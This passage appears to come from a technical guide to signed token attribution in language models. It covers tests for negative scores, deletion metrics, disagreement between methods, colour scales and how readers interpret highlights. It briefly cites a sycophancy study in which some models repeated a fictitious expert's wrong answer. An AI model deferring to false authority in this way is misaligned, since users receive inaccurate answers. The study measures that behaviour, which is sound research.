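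### Checking one token

To check a token with a negative score:

1. Fix the target score and measure it on the original prompt. For a whole response, keep the original response and rescore it after every edit.
2. Delete the token, along with any words that make no sense without it.
3. Replace it with a filler and with several words that could plausibly stand there, some close to it in meaning and some not.
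4. Repeat all of this with an important neighbour removed, and compare each result with the original token in that same shortened prompt.
5. Record how often the target score rises, and by how much.

Here is the procedure for "Rome" in "Anna moved from Rome to Paris and now speaks", with invented probabilities for "French". The changes are in nats, relative to the prompt with "Rome" in the same column:

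| In place of "Rome" | "Paris" present | Change | Filler for "Paris" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome (original) | 60% | | 1.2% | |
| "from Rome" deleted | 72% | +0.18 | 3.5% | +1.07 |
| Filler | 73% | +0.20 | 4.0% | +1.20 |
| London | 70% | +0.15 | 3.0% | +0.92 |
| Lyon | 85% | +0.35 | 60% | +3.91 |
| Milan | 58% | −0.03 | 1.1% | −0.09 |

The target score rises in eight of the ten comparisons and hardly changes in the other two, which supports the negative sign. Both exceptions involve "Milan", which suggests that any Italian city, not just "Rome", lowers the model's score for "French". The rises are much larger when "Paris" is missing. A Shapley value averages over cases with and without "Paris", so it would overstate how much deleting "Rome" from the real prompt would raise the score.

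If replacing the token with the filler raises the target score, but deleting it or substituting a plausible word doesn't, the filler probably caused the negative score. If the edits raise the score only when a certain neighbour is present, the token is acting on that neighbour, as "not" does on "good". Any edit can move the target score a little, so it helps to compare these changes with those from making the same kinds of edits to a few tokens that shouldn't matter.

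Tests that use plausible replacements deserve the most weight with chat models. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, rankings of attribution methods stayed similar across three language models that rewrote the text fluently. The rankings differed widely when the edits were deletions, placeholder tokens or attention cuts. With a version fine-tuned for the task, all the kinds of edit gave similar rankings.

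The check takes 12 model runs here, which is little compute for one suspicious token but a lot if repeated for every token in a long document. Madsen and colleagues criticize attribution in general for often measuring local sensitivity instead of the effect of a change people care about. This check measures the effect of a change the user chooses.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test evaluates a whole set of scores at once. It removes tokens from highest attribution score to lowest and records the target score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the target score should fall quickly.

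Liang and colleagues used a version of this test for DeltaTrace, which divides a measured change in log-probability among the tokens. They masked the explained tokens with end-of-text tokens in 20 steps and rescored the original response after each step. They then rescaled the results so that the full prompt scored 1 and the fully masked prompt scored 0, and clipped values to that range. Finally, they replaced each value with the lowest so far, so the curve could never rise.

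They report two measures, and lower is better for both. *RISE* is the area under this curve. *Magnitude Aligned Scoring* (MAS) also penalises the gap between the remaining share of the target score and the remaining share of positive attribution. MAS sets all negative scores to zero before ranking the tokens.

These steps hide most errors in negative scores. Suppose four tokens have true effects of +3 for A, +2 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D, and the effects simply add up. The target score is 4 on the full prompt and 0 on the fully masked one. Three invented sets of scores give these results, removing one token at a time:

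| Scores | Removal order | Target score at each step | Curve after processing | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | A, B, C, D | 4, 1, −1, −1, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| C gets −1 and D gets 0 | A, B, D, C | 4, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| D gets +2.5 | A, D, B, C | 4, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Giving C the negative score that belongs to D does not change RISE. Once the test has removed every supporting token, the target score is at or below its value on the masked prompt, and the processing sets all later values to zero. MAS is also the same for both sets, at about 0.23. Scoring D as strong support makes the result worse, but the running minimum hides the rise from 1 to 2 when the test removes D. Without the running minimum, RISE would be 0.31.

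The RISE test penalises a method that gives a negative score to a token that supports the output, because the test then removes that token too late. So a good RISE result is some evidence that the strongest supporting tokens have positive scores, but little evidence that the tokens with negative scores oppose the output.

Liang and colleagues ran these tests on 1,243 examples that came with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026). The examples cover 13 tasks, including finding numbers hidden in long texts, following chains of variable assignments, answering questions that combine several facts, and solving mathematics problems. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE among seven methods on 10 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. Its largest improvement in RISE over FlashTrace was on mathematics, where it scored 0.232 compared with 0.349.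 It did worse when the model had to retrieve many keys at once, with a RISE of 0.429 for eight keys, compared with 0.352 for FlashTrace.

On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 tasks and on MAS in 12. It also recovered more of the annotated evidence on most tasks, but this test used only positive scores. These results are good evidence that DeltaTrace finds supporting text. They don't show whether its negative scores are right, because none of the measures rewards a method for identifying a token whose removal makes the response more likely.

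Deletion tests can also rank a method poorly even when it correctly measures the effect of each single deletion. One method in the comparison masks parts of the input separately and measures each effect. On the longest variable-tracking task, its RISE was 0.466, worse than DeltaTrace's 0.140. Redundant evidence can cause this, because each copy gets a low score, so the test removes it late.

A random order is therefore a useful comparison. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked the highest-scoring tokens, had a second model fill the gaps with fluent text, and increased the share of masked tokens until Gemma's label changed or the share reached 50%. When GPT-J filled the gaps in film reviews, gradient norm needed to mask an average of 40% of the tokens for the instruction-tuned model, integrated gradients 45% and a random order 44%. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random order.

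### Variants that mishandle signs

Some deletion tests remove tokens in order of the absolute value of their scores, largest first. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that process images and text, uses this order and treats a fast drop in the response's score as a sign of a faithful explanation. If the scores are signed, this order removes tokens with large negative scores early. When those scores are correct, removing the tokens raises the response's score, and the test would count this as a failure.

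*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows that ranking a language model's internal components by absolute contribution selects large negative ones, and that removing these can raise the target logit. The paper measures how specific each ranking is by dividing the drop in the target logit by the average change in other logits. Ranking by net contribution did best on this measure, and the absolute ranking did worst.

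*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from speech transcripts, reports each word's average signed score and describes it as showing whether the word supports or opposes a dementia prediction. Its deletion test masks high-scoring tokens and checks whether the predicted probability falls, so it tests the supporting words but not the opposing ones.

*Soft* tests keep or remove each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score. In the sufficiency version that Huang and Chan describe, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of keeping the token. This requires scores between 0 and 1, so negative scores must be converted first. Rescaling scores of −2, 0 and +3 linearly to this range gives 0, 0.4 and 1, so the test would keep the irrelevant token (original score 0) 40% of the time. If negative scores were set to zero instead, the test would always remove both the opposing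 token and the irrelevant one.

Huang and Chan also found that the test keeps more tokens for methods with higher average scores, so those methods can look better for that reason alone. They fix this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average. For example, squaring 0.9 and 0.4 gives 0.81 and 0.16, which lowers their average from 0.65 to about 0.49. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still can't check a score's sign. It measures the change in the model's output distribution as a distance, which is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the target became more or less likely.

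### Removing the most negative tokens first

Negative scores can be tested by reversing the removal order, starting with the most negative token and stopping when no tokens with negative scores are left. If the signs are right, the target score should rise above its value on the full prompt. In the four-token example, removing D raises it from 4 to 5. With the incorrect scores that swap C and D, C is removed first and the target score stays at 4. This test separates two sets of scores that had the same RISE and MAS.

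The results should stay in the units of the target score, with no upper cut-off and no running minimum, because the purpose of the test is to detect a rise above the original value. Two comparisons make the curve easier to interpret. One removes the same number of random tokens, ideally of a similar kind, such as punctuation if most of the negative tokens are punctuation. The other is the sum of the removed tokens' scores with the sign reversed, which is the expected rise if the effects add up. For "not good", the Shapley value of "not" correctly predicts a rise, but removing the word raises the target score by 3.5 rather than the predicted 2 because "not" interacts with "good".

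Removing tokens cumulatively can also hide individual errors, because one large rise in the target score can outweigh several small falls. Removing each negative token on its own as well, and reporting the share of removals that raise the score, helps reveal these errors. With 40 negative tokens, this takes 40 extra runs.

Some existing tests remove the lowest-ranked inputs first, but usually for a different purpose. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) removes the most influential tokens first in one run and the least influential first in another, up to 20% of the context, and combines the two results. It hides tokens by blocking attention to them, which leaves the positions of the other tokens unchanged. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a study of image classifiers, removes the lowest-ranked regions first to check that accuracy stays high, since these regions should be uninformative.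 With signed scores, the lowest-ranked inputs should oppose the output, so removing them should raise the target score. A flat target score would then be evidence against the negative scores. Accuracy is a less sensitive measure because it can stay the same while the target score rises.

*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) tested automated essay graders by deleting words, starting with those that integrated gradients ranked lowest. A grader built on BERT kept at least 95% of its original performance after losing a quarter of the words. The grader could therefore do without those words, but the test doesn't show whether they were lowering the grades, because the study measured performance across the essays and didn't track whether individual grades rose.

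### When methods disagree about the sign

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 19 called the direction of a feature's contribution critical information. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Only one of the 25 thought the values from different methods were directly comparable.

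The researchers turned these answers into measures of agreement. *Sign agreement* takes the k features with the largest absolute scores from each method and calculates

sign agreement = (features in both top-k lists with the same sign) / k

Suppose one method's top three tokens are "Paris" (+3.4), "Rome" (−0.7) and "moved" (+0.3), while another's are "Paris" (+2.0), "Rome" (+0.7) and "speaks" (+0.4). Both lists include "Paris" and "Rome", but only "Paris" has the same sign in both, so the sign agreement is 1/3.

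A low sign agreement can mean that the signs differ or that the lists contain different tokens. Dividing it by *feature agreement*, the share of top-k features that appear in both lists, gives the fraction of shared features whose signs match. Feature agreement is 2/3 here, so the signs match for half of the shared tokens. Krishna and colleagues report a sign agreement of 0.92 and a feature agreement of 0.95 between LIME and KernelSHAP for image regions, so the two methods gave the same sign to about 97% of the regions they both ranked highly.

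Agreement on text was much lower. The researchers applied six methods to an LSTM, a type of network that predates today's language models, that sorts news items into four topics. For 7,600 test items, they compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. *Rank agreement*, the share of top-k words that appear in the same position in both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. *Signed rank agreement*, which also requires the same sign, was below 0.1 for most pairs too. It can't exceed rank agreement, so its low value may come entirely from differences in order. The researchers describe the disagreement as severe on all their measures, but they show sign agreement for text only as a heat map.

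In one study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, compared with 7% for gradient × input. Many gave reasons unrelated to the prediction, such as how recent or well known the method was. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

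Studies of language models have mostly compared which inputs matter, not whether their scores are positive or negative. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared four methods on summaries by two older models, using 500 articles from each of two datasets. The methods differed greatly in which sentences they ranked highest and in what order. Splitting each article into groups of related sentences and explaining each group separately reduced the disagreement. Aswani and Shetty didn't measure whether the methods agreed on sign.

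*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined how language models explain their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. The models rated the importance of each feature and proposed edits that would change the decision. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, the edits often changed features that the model had rated as less important. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. The comparison covers only importance, so a feature could rank highly in both explanations even if its stated direction was wrong.

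When two methods give a token opposite signs, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output score and divide the input into the same units, then comparing how each handles missing inputs. They argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same reference and alter the input in the same way, because otherwise they measure different things.

Attribution methods can agree on a sign that is wrong for a particular purpose. Shapley values and integrated gradients give "good" the same sign in "not good", but that sign would mislead someone who wanted to delete the word. Anyone who plans to edit the prompt should test that edit, even if every method agrees on the token's sign.

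## Turning signed scores into colours and bars

Scores with the right signs can still mislead when displayed. Before drawing colours or bars, software usually merges token scores into word or sentence scores, applies a rule for negative values and rescales the numbers. Any of these steps can reverse the sign a reader sees or hide a large effect.

### Merging tokens into words

Suppose a word consists of three tokens with scores of +0.4, −0.1 and −1.2 nats. The word's score depends on the rule for combining them:

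| Rule | Score of the word |
|---|---|
| Sum | −0.9 |
| Mean | −0.3 |
| Score with the largest absolute value | −1.2 |
| Maximum | +0.4 |
| First token only | +0.4 |
| Negative scores set to zero, then summed | +0.4 |
| Absolute values, then summed | 1.7 |

For additive methods, summing a word's token scores is the best rule. The sum keeps the same unit, so −0.9 nats still means multiplying the probability by 0.41, and the word scores still add up to the measured difference. The mean always has the same sign as the sum, but it makes words with many tokens look weaker. The maximum is negative only if all the word's tokens have negative scores, so a word that counts against the output can easily look like support for it.

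Merging should come before setting negative scores to zero. The reverse order gives this word +0.4, while merging first gives −0.9, which a positive-only display would then leave blank.

For leave-one-out scores, finding the effect of deleting the word takes one more run of the model with all three tokens removed, because none of these rules gives that effect. *Fine-tuning Electra and interpreting with Captum Integrated Gradients*, a notebook that trains a small sentiment classifier, also warns that some scores may depend heavily on how the software splits words into tokens.

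### Merging words into sentences

If one word in a sentence scores +3.0 and another −2.9, the sentence scores +0.1, about the same as a sentence that doesn't matter. But the first score means multiplying the probability by about 20, and the second means dividing it by about 18. A display can show both effects by giving each sentence one total for its positive scores and one for its negative scores, drawn as two bars in opposite directions from zero.

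Another option is to add up only the positive scores, as Liang and colleagues do when they use DeltaTrace to find the sentences that support an answer. The sentence above then scores 3.0 and ranks near the top. But positive-only sums also grow with length, because positive and negative noise no longer cancel out. A sentence with 20 tokens at +0.05 and 20 at −0.05 has a net score of 0 but a positive sum of 1.0, so it would rank above a short sentence whose one important word scores +0.8.

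*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sums token scores over words, sentences, lines or paragraphs and rescales the colours to match. In one example, a prompt for recommending restaurant dishes includes three sample recommendations, and the model suggests quiche to a user who can't eat eggs. When scores are summed by sentence, the tool strongly highlights the analysis in the second sample. The next line of that sample recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. A developer could correct that line and run the prompt again.

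Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments can look more important than their scores warrant, because they cover more of the screen and their totals include more tokens. This wasn't a major problem in their trials, since short segments such as punctuation didn't get high scores, but they describe that evidence as anecdotal. Users can switch to a view with a separate box for each token.

In a film review on SHAP's text plot page, one merged passage of 82 tokens scores +1.306, and the single token "ran" scores −0.396. Ignoring sign, the passage's total is 3.3 times as large as the score for "ran", but its average per token is only 0.016, about 1/25 as large. The plot prints "1.306 / 82", so a reader can see the total and work out the average. SHAP's view for translation and other text-to-text models instead divides each group's total by its number of tokens.

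The total is better for deciding whether to keep a passage, while the score per token is better for finding short stretches of text with a strong effect.

### Keeping, folding or dropping negative scores

A display can keep the signs, show absolute values, or show only the positive scores. For the prompt about Anna, where the target score is the log-probability of "French", the results are:

| Display | "Paris" (+3.40) | "Rome" (−0.70) | "Anna" (+0.01) | What the reader can't tell |
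|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Strong positive colour | Weak negative colour | Blank | |
| Absolute values | Strong colour | Weak colour | Blank | Whether "Rome" raises or lowers the score |
| Positive only | Strong colour | Blank | Blank | Whether "Rome" lowers the score or does nothing |

Showing only positive scores is enough to find the passage that supports an answer, but it leaves out the words needed to explain why the answer wasn't more probable. Showing absolute values reveals which words had large scores, but a reader can easily mistake a strong opposing word for support.

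Captum's functions for images and time series can show positive, negative, absolute or signed scores. They show absolute values by default, which is easy to overlook. Captum's text display always keeps the signs.

The same choice applies when summarising scores over many texts. If "but" scores +2 in one review and −2 in another, its signed average is 0 and its average absolute value is 2. An example in SHAP's documentation ranks tokens by the sum of their absolute scores over ten film reviews. The word "a" ranks very high, partly because it occurs so often. Using each token's largest absolute score across the reviews removes the effect of frequency, but a single unusual review can then determine a token's rank.

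Many explanations never show negative scores because they list only the top few tokens. Sun and colleagues evaluate highlights by sorting tokens from highest score to lowest and keeping the top five, since readers tend to focus on a few causes. A token with a negative score can appear in such a list only if fewer than five tokens score zero or higher.

### Positive-only and net ratios

In their study of sycophancy, Nguyen and colleagues wanted a single number for how much a response depended on the fictitious expert as opposed to the question. They used

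expert share = positive scores of expert tokens / (positive scores of expert tokens + positive scores of question tokens)

In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the share was higher for responses that repeated the expert's wrong answer than for responses that resisted it. The difference was statistically significant in 24 of them.

They also tried a net version that includes the negative scores in all three sums. In their comparison, the positive-only share differed significantly between the two kinds of response in 57 of 75 configurations, and the net share in only 31. (The study doesn't explain why this comparison has 75 configurations and its main results have 30.) One reason for the gap is that positive and negative scores can cancel in the denominator. Here are two nearly identical responses with invented scores:

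| Response | Expert tokens | Question tokens | Positive-only share | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5.0, −4.5 | +4.0, −4.4 | 5 / 9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
| Second | +5.0, −4.5 | +3.8, −4.4 | 5 / 8.8 = 0.57 | 0.5 / −0.1 = −5 |

Changing one question token's score by 0.2 hardly moves the positive-only share, but it changes the net share from 5 to −5, and neither 5 nor −5 makes sense as a share. About half of all token scores in the study are negative, so we should expect totals close to zero.

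The comparison favours the positive-only ratio, but it isn't evidence that the negative scores are uninformative, because dividing by a total close to zero would add noise even if every score were exact. Subtracting the two net totals avoids the division and gives 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 for the first response and 1.1 for the second.

The positive-only share has its own weakness because it counts noise as support. Suppose no token has a real effect and every score is random. If the text about the expert has 40 tokens and the question has 80, the expert text's share will be about 1/3, because the question has twice as many tokens that can score positive. So a share of 0.5 isn't a neutral point, although the study describes it as an equal contribution. It is more informative to compare responses whose prompts have the same layout, as the study's main test does, than to compare a single share with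 0.5.

### Rescaling

Most colour scales need numbers between −1 and 1. Here are four ways of rescaling the scores for the prompt about Anna:

| Rule | "Paris" (+3.40) | "Rome" (−0.70) | "Anna" (+0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest absolute score | +1.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Divide by the sum of absolute scores | +0.83 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Divide by the plain sum | +1.25 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
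| Map the lowest score to −1 and the highest to +1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.65 |

The first two rules preserve each score's sign and keep zero at zero. Sun and colleagues use the second rule for leave-one-out and integrated gradients because leave-one-out can produce negative scores and the size of integrated gradients scores depends on the scale of the embeddings. Under this rule, each rescaled score is the token's share of the total absolute score, with its original sign.

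As with cut-offs based on shares, these shares are no longer in nats, so a display could show strong colours for a prompt that hardly affects the output. The shares also depend on the length of the text. Adding 100 irrelevant tokens that each score +0.05 or −0.05 would cut the share of "Paris" from 0.83 to 0.37, even though its own score would stay the same.

Dividing by the plain sum is risky because the sum can be close to zero or negative. A negative sum reverses every sign.

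Rescaling scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes +1 moves zero. Argilla's *Analyzing predictions with model explainability methods*, a tutorial for an early version of a tool for reviewing datasets, rescales SHAP values this way to fit the range the tool's display requires, with positive values in blue and negative ones in red. In the table, "Anna" gets −0.65 after rescaling, so it would appear clearly red although it has almost no effect. "Rome" would also look as strong as "Paris".

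The rule can also make supporting tokens look as if they oppose the prediction. If a text has three tokens that score +0.2, +1.0 and +3.0, the rule rescales them to −1.00, −0.43 and +1.00, so two tokens that support the prediction appear in red. Dividing by the largest absolute score would also keep the scores between −1 and +1, but all three tokens would stay blue.

### When one token takes all the colour

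In one Qwen3-8B response from Nguyen and colleagues, the first token of the prompt, "The", had the highest score, 101.1, and a full stop had the second highest, 33.6. If the largest score sets the colour scale, the full stop is shaded at a third of full intensity, and a token that scores 5 at a twentieth.

That would be almost invisible in Captum's text display, which starts from white and darkens a positive token in whole steps, up to 50 for a score of 1. Dividing the scores in this example by 101.1 before displaying them would leave every positive token with an original score below about 2.0 pure white.

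Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the first token dominates in the responses of their five models:

| Model | First token scores highest | First token in the top five | Median ratio to the second-highest score | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B | 21.2% | 80.8% | 1.45 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 0.1% | 7.4% | 1.91 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 68.3% | 1.42 | 9.5 |
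| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.4% | 68.9% | 1.48 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 20.7% | 1.73 | 28.1 |

The ratios cover only the responses where the first token scores highest. For Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct, that is about 5 of its 5,130 responses, so its median means little. For the other models, the first token's score was typically 1.4 to 1.7 times the second-highest, which makes the other tokens paler but still visible. The example with 101.1 has an unusually high ratio of 3.0, but a tenth of Qwen3-8B's cases were above 3.29.

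The counts also leave out first tokens with large negative scores. In another of the study's examples, the first token's score is negative and ranks 288th. A negative score like this would make the rest of the text look just as pale if its absolute value were the largest.

One remedy is **clipping**, which gives every score above a certain size the same full colour. Liang and colleagues clip at ±2.5 nats in their main example, so a token gets full colour if its score corresponds to a factor of about 12 or more on the probability. A fixed limit in nats also gives each colour the same meaning in every prompt. However, +3 and +30 look identical, so the number should be available on request.

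Captum's image and time series functions set the limit by adding up the absolute scores from smallest to largest until they reach 98% of the total. The last score added gets full colour. This works for images, where a few extreme pixels out of thousands may make up the remaining 2%, but it would rarely help with a short prompt. If one token accounts for more than 2% of the total, the sum can't reach 98% without it, so that token sets the scale and the rule clips nothing. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the largest score nearly always exceeds 2%. For short prompts, it works better to set the limit by rank, for example by giving full colour to the five largest scores.

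**Excluding fixed prompt text.** In the example with 101.1, nine of the ten highest scores were on fixed text, such as the opening instructions. Nguyen and colleagues leave this text out of the expert share because it contains no information about the expert or the question. They also tested prompts with randomly chosen openings to check that their conclusions didn't depend on the opening wording. A display that excludes tokens should show them in grey and give the sum of their scores, since the remaining scores no longer add up to the whole difference.

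Captum's heatmaps for language models print each score in its cell, so readers can see the value even when the cell is pale. This is practical for a few dozen tokens. For longer texts, SHAP's text plot shows the score of a piece of text when the user clicks on it.

Tenney and colleagues let users adjust colour intensity, which makes widely spread scores easier to see. Higher intensity also makes noise look stronger, so the scale should remain visible.

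Colours can be compared across texts or outputs only if they share a scale. SHAP uses one colour range for all the texts in a plot. In its text-to-text view, the brightest red marks the highest score of any input token for any output token. If a reader selects an output token with small scores, the text therefore looks pale, which correctly shows that the effects are small.

### Colour conventions

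Red can mark positive or negative scores, depending on the software. The conventions in the table below come from the documentation or code of the tools named so far and three others: Inseq, a library for explaining text generation; DIANNA, a general explanation library; and Google's explanation service. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* documents that service's options for highlighting areas of an input.

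| Tool | Positive score | Negative score | Full colour at |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, text plot | Red | Blue | Highest score |
| Inseq | Red (see below) | Blue | Highest score, mirrored for negatives |
| Captum, text display | Green | Red | ±1 |
| Captum, language model plots | Blue | Red | Largest absolute score (heatmaps) |
| Argilla, early version | Blue | Red | ±1 |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, signed methods | Green | Red | ±1 |
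| Google Cloud, first option | Green | Pink | Not stated |
| Google Cloud, second option | Yellow | Blue | Not stated |
| DIANNA, stable version | Blue | Red | ±1 |
| DIANNA, latest version | Red | Blue | ±1 |
| Liang and colleagues, main example | Teal | Coral | ±2.5 nats |

Inseq uses a colour map that runs through red, transparent and blue, but its code doesn't specify which end is positive. Red is presumably positive, as in SHAP, because Inseq's developers adapted the display from SHAP's.

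The colour reversal between DIANNA's two versions is easy to miss because only the name of the default colour map changed, from "RdBu" to "bwr". Anyone who upgrades the library and runs the same code will get a plot with the colours swapped. The colours can also swap when a user views SHAP values in Argilla, where a word that was red in SHAP's own plot turns blue.

Captum uses blue in two ways. In its language model plots, blue marks positive scores, but in its image displays it marks absolute values, so the same blue can belong to a negative score. The Learning Interpretability Tool avoids this problem with separate scales. Unsigned scores appear in purple, and signed scores run from red to green. (One of the tool's captions describes the second scale as pink to green.)

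The most common forms of colour blindness make red and green hard to tell apart, which is a problem for Captum's text display and the Learning Interpretability Tool. Blue and red are easier to distinguish. Google Cloud recommends its yellow-to-blue option, viridis, for people with colour blindness.

A display can also mark the sign without colour, so that it is clear in black and white. Captum's bar chart for a whole response draws positive scores above the axis and negative scores below it. Coloured text can include plus or minus signs, or underline words with negative scores.

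A signed scale needs a neutral colour at zero, usually white or transparent. Captum's heatmaps fix white at zero and extend the scale equally far in both directions. The viridis colour map is green at its midpoint, so on a scale centred on zero, a token with no effect would appear green, which means support in several other tools.

The two ends of the colour scale should also look equally strong. Captum's text display shows a +1 token in green at 50% lightness and a −1 token in red at 60%, where 100% is white. But the eye is more sensitive to green than to red, so the red token looks darker. Its relative luminance, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, is 0.23, while the green token's is 0.53.

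### What a legend should contain

A legend has to name the target score, because explaining the opposite label can reverse the signs. In the Electra notebook's sentiment classifier, a favourable word turns from green to red when the explained class changes from "positive" to "negative". Captum's text display shows the explained class in a column beside the text, but not the reference or the error in the sum of the scores, although the code has a field for that error.

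The wording of the legend also matters. Argilla's tutorial describes red tokens as leading the model, in some cases, to predict a different label. This is true of a word that supports a rival label, but a comma can also be red because it draws attention away from the evidence. The legend "Lowers the score compared with the reference" is accurate for any additive method.

The main figure of Liang and colleagues comes close to a complete legend. It gives the target (the full response and its end marker), the reference (end-of-text tokens in place of the explained ones), the limit of the colour scale, and the rule for merging tokens into names. For the prompt about Anna, a legend with the same information could read:

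- **Target:** log-probability of "French" as the next token.
- **Reference:** padding tokens in place of "Anna", "Rome" and "Paris".
- **Colours:** blue raises the target score compared with the reference, red lowers it, white is 0, and full colour starts at ±2.5 nats.
- **Grey words:** not scored.
- **Merging:** a word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.
- **Check:** the scores add up to +2.71 nats, and the measured difference is +2.71 nats.

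## How people read positive and negative highlights

Readers can misjudge a display even when the scores are right and the legend is complete. Most experiments on this used unsigned highlights, where a darker colour means a more important word. A few used signed highlights, but they measured whether the colours helped people with a task, such as spotting fake reviews. Few studies have tested whether people understand a negative score, so most of the evidence is indirect.

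### How important a coloured word looks

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues told 50 crowdworkers that a model had judged the sentiment of short reviews. Each worker saw 150 sentences, with every word shaded somewhere between white and red. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"), for a total of 7,500 ratings.

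The researchers chose the shades at random, so a word's shade did not depend on its length or meaning. If longer words got higher ratings than shorter ones with the same shade, the difference had to come from the reader.

The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the display as intended. But other factors shifted the ratings too. The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 English speakers and integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. These are some of the factors that had a statistically significant effect:

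| Factor | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word itself | Yes | Not tested | No |

In the first experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise is probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly favourable or unfavourable words got higher ratings than mild words with the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people partly answered the easier question of which words would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why it would be important.

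That habit could affect how people read negative scores. In the sycophancy study by Nguyen and colleagues, the largest negative scores fell mostly on punctuation and function words. Readers may dismiss such scores whether or not the effect is real. The effect of sentiment is less certain than the effect of word length because it didn't reappear with integrated gradients.

People also judged shades relative to one another. One participant counted four levels of highlighting in a sentence and gave the third-darkest word a 3. On a signed display, the −0.70 for "Rome" may therefore look weak beside the +3.40 for "Paris" but much stronger in a sentence of pale words, even on the same colour scale. Participants seemed to treat very pale words and white words as belonging to different categories, although their scores were almost equal. Leaving words white when the magnitude of their score is below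 a stated cut-off would avoid suggesting this difference.

In the third experiment, each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with a bar chart and 50 with corrected colours. The bars were separate from the text and had fixed limits at 0 and 1. They removed the effect of word length almost completely, but not the effect of a word's rank within the sentence. The corrected colours used a statistical model of the earlier ratings to lighten words that people tend to overrate and darken words they tend to underrate. This removed the drift over the course of the experiment but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

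Bars for signed scores can point up or down from zero, as in Captum's chart for a whole response. The bars in this experiment only pointed up, so it is still unknown whether people read downward bars correctly.

### Where the minus signs went

The rating scale ran only from unimportant to important, so it could not record whether a word counted for or against the label. A reader who correctly understood that "not" counted strongly against the label "positive" could answer 7, because the word mattered a lot, or 1, because it did not support the label.

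In the experiment with integrated gradients, the researchers also had to do something with negative scores, which that method routinely produces. Their display had a single colour and a scale from 0 to 1, and they describe the scores only as "normalized". At least three treatments fit that description. Here is what each does to three words with scores of +0.8, 0 and −0.4:

| Treatment | +0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
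|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, divided by the largest | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative scores set to zero, then divided by the largest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score mapped to 0 and highest to 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

With absolute values, the opposing word looks half as important as the supporting one. With the second treatment it looks irrelevant, and with the third it looks less important than a word that had no effect. The finding about word length holds in all three cases, because it comes from comparing words with the same shade. But the experiment can't show how people interpret negative scores, because no participant saw a score shown as negative.

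### Neighbouring words

A word's colour can change how important the next word looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using the same rating question and 150 Wikipedia sentences, which contain many multi-word names. Sixty-four people rated words shaded at random, and 36 others rated words shaded according to Shapley values from a fact-checking model.

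In a common phrase such as "New York", a dark shade on "New" made "York" look more important, even though the shades were random. The researchers call this *assimilation*. When the two words didn't form a phrase, they found the opposite effect, *contrast*, where a dark neighbour made a word look less important.

With Shapley values, the neighbour on the right affected a word's rating more clearly than the one on the left when both words were in the same phrase. Readers rated words with pale highlights closer to that neighbour's importance, and words with medium highlights further from it. The researchers treat their results as proof that such effects exist, but warn against assuming the same pattern in other displays.

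Signed displays often put opposite colours side by side. In "not good", the Shapley values are −2 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". Contrast could make both colours look stronger than they are, while assimilation could make readers overlook the pale colour of "good" and see the whole phrase as negative. Jacovi and colleagues asked only about importance, so we can't tell from their data which happens. Merging the phrase into one score avoids the problem within the phrase but loses the separate signs.

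### Signed highlights as help with a decision

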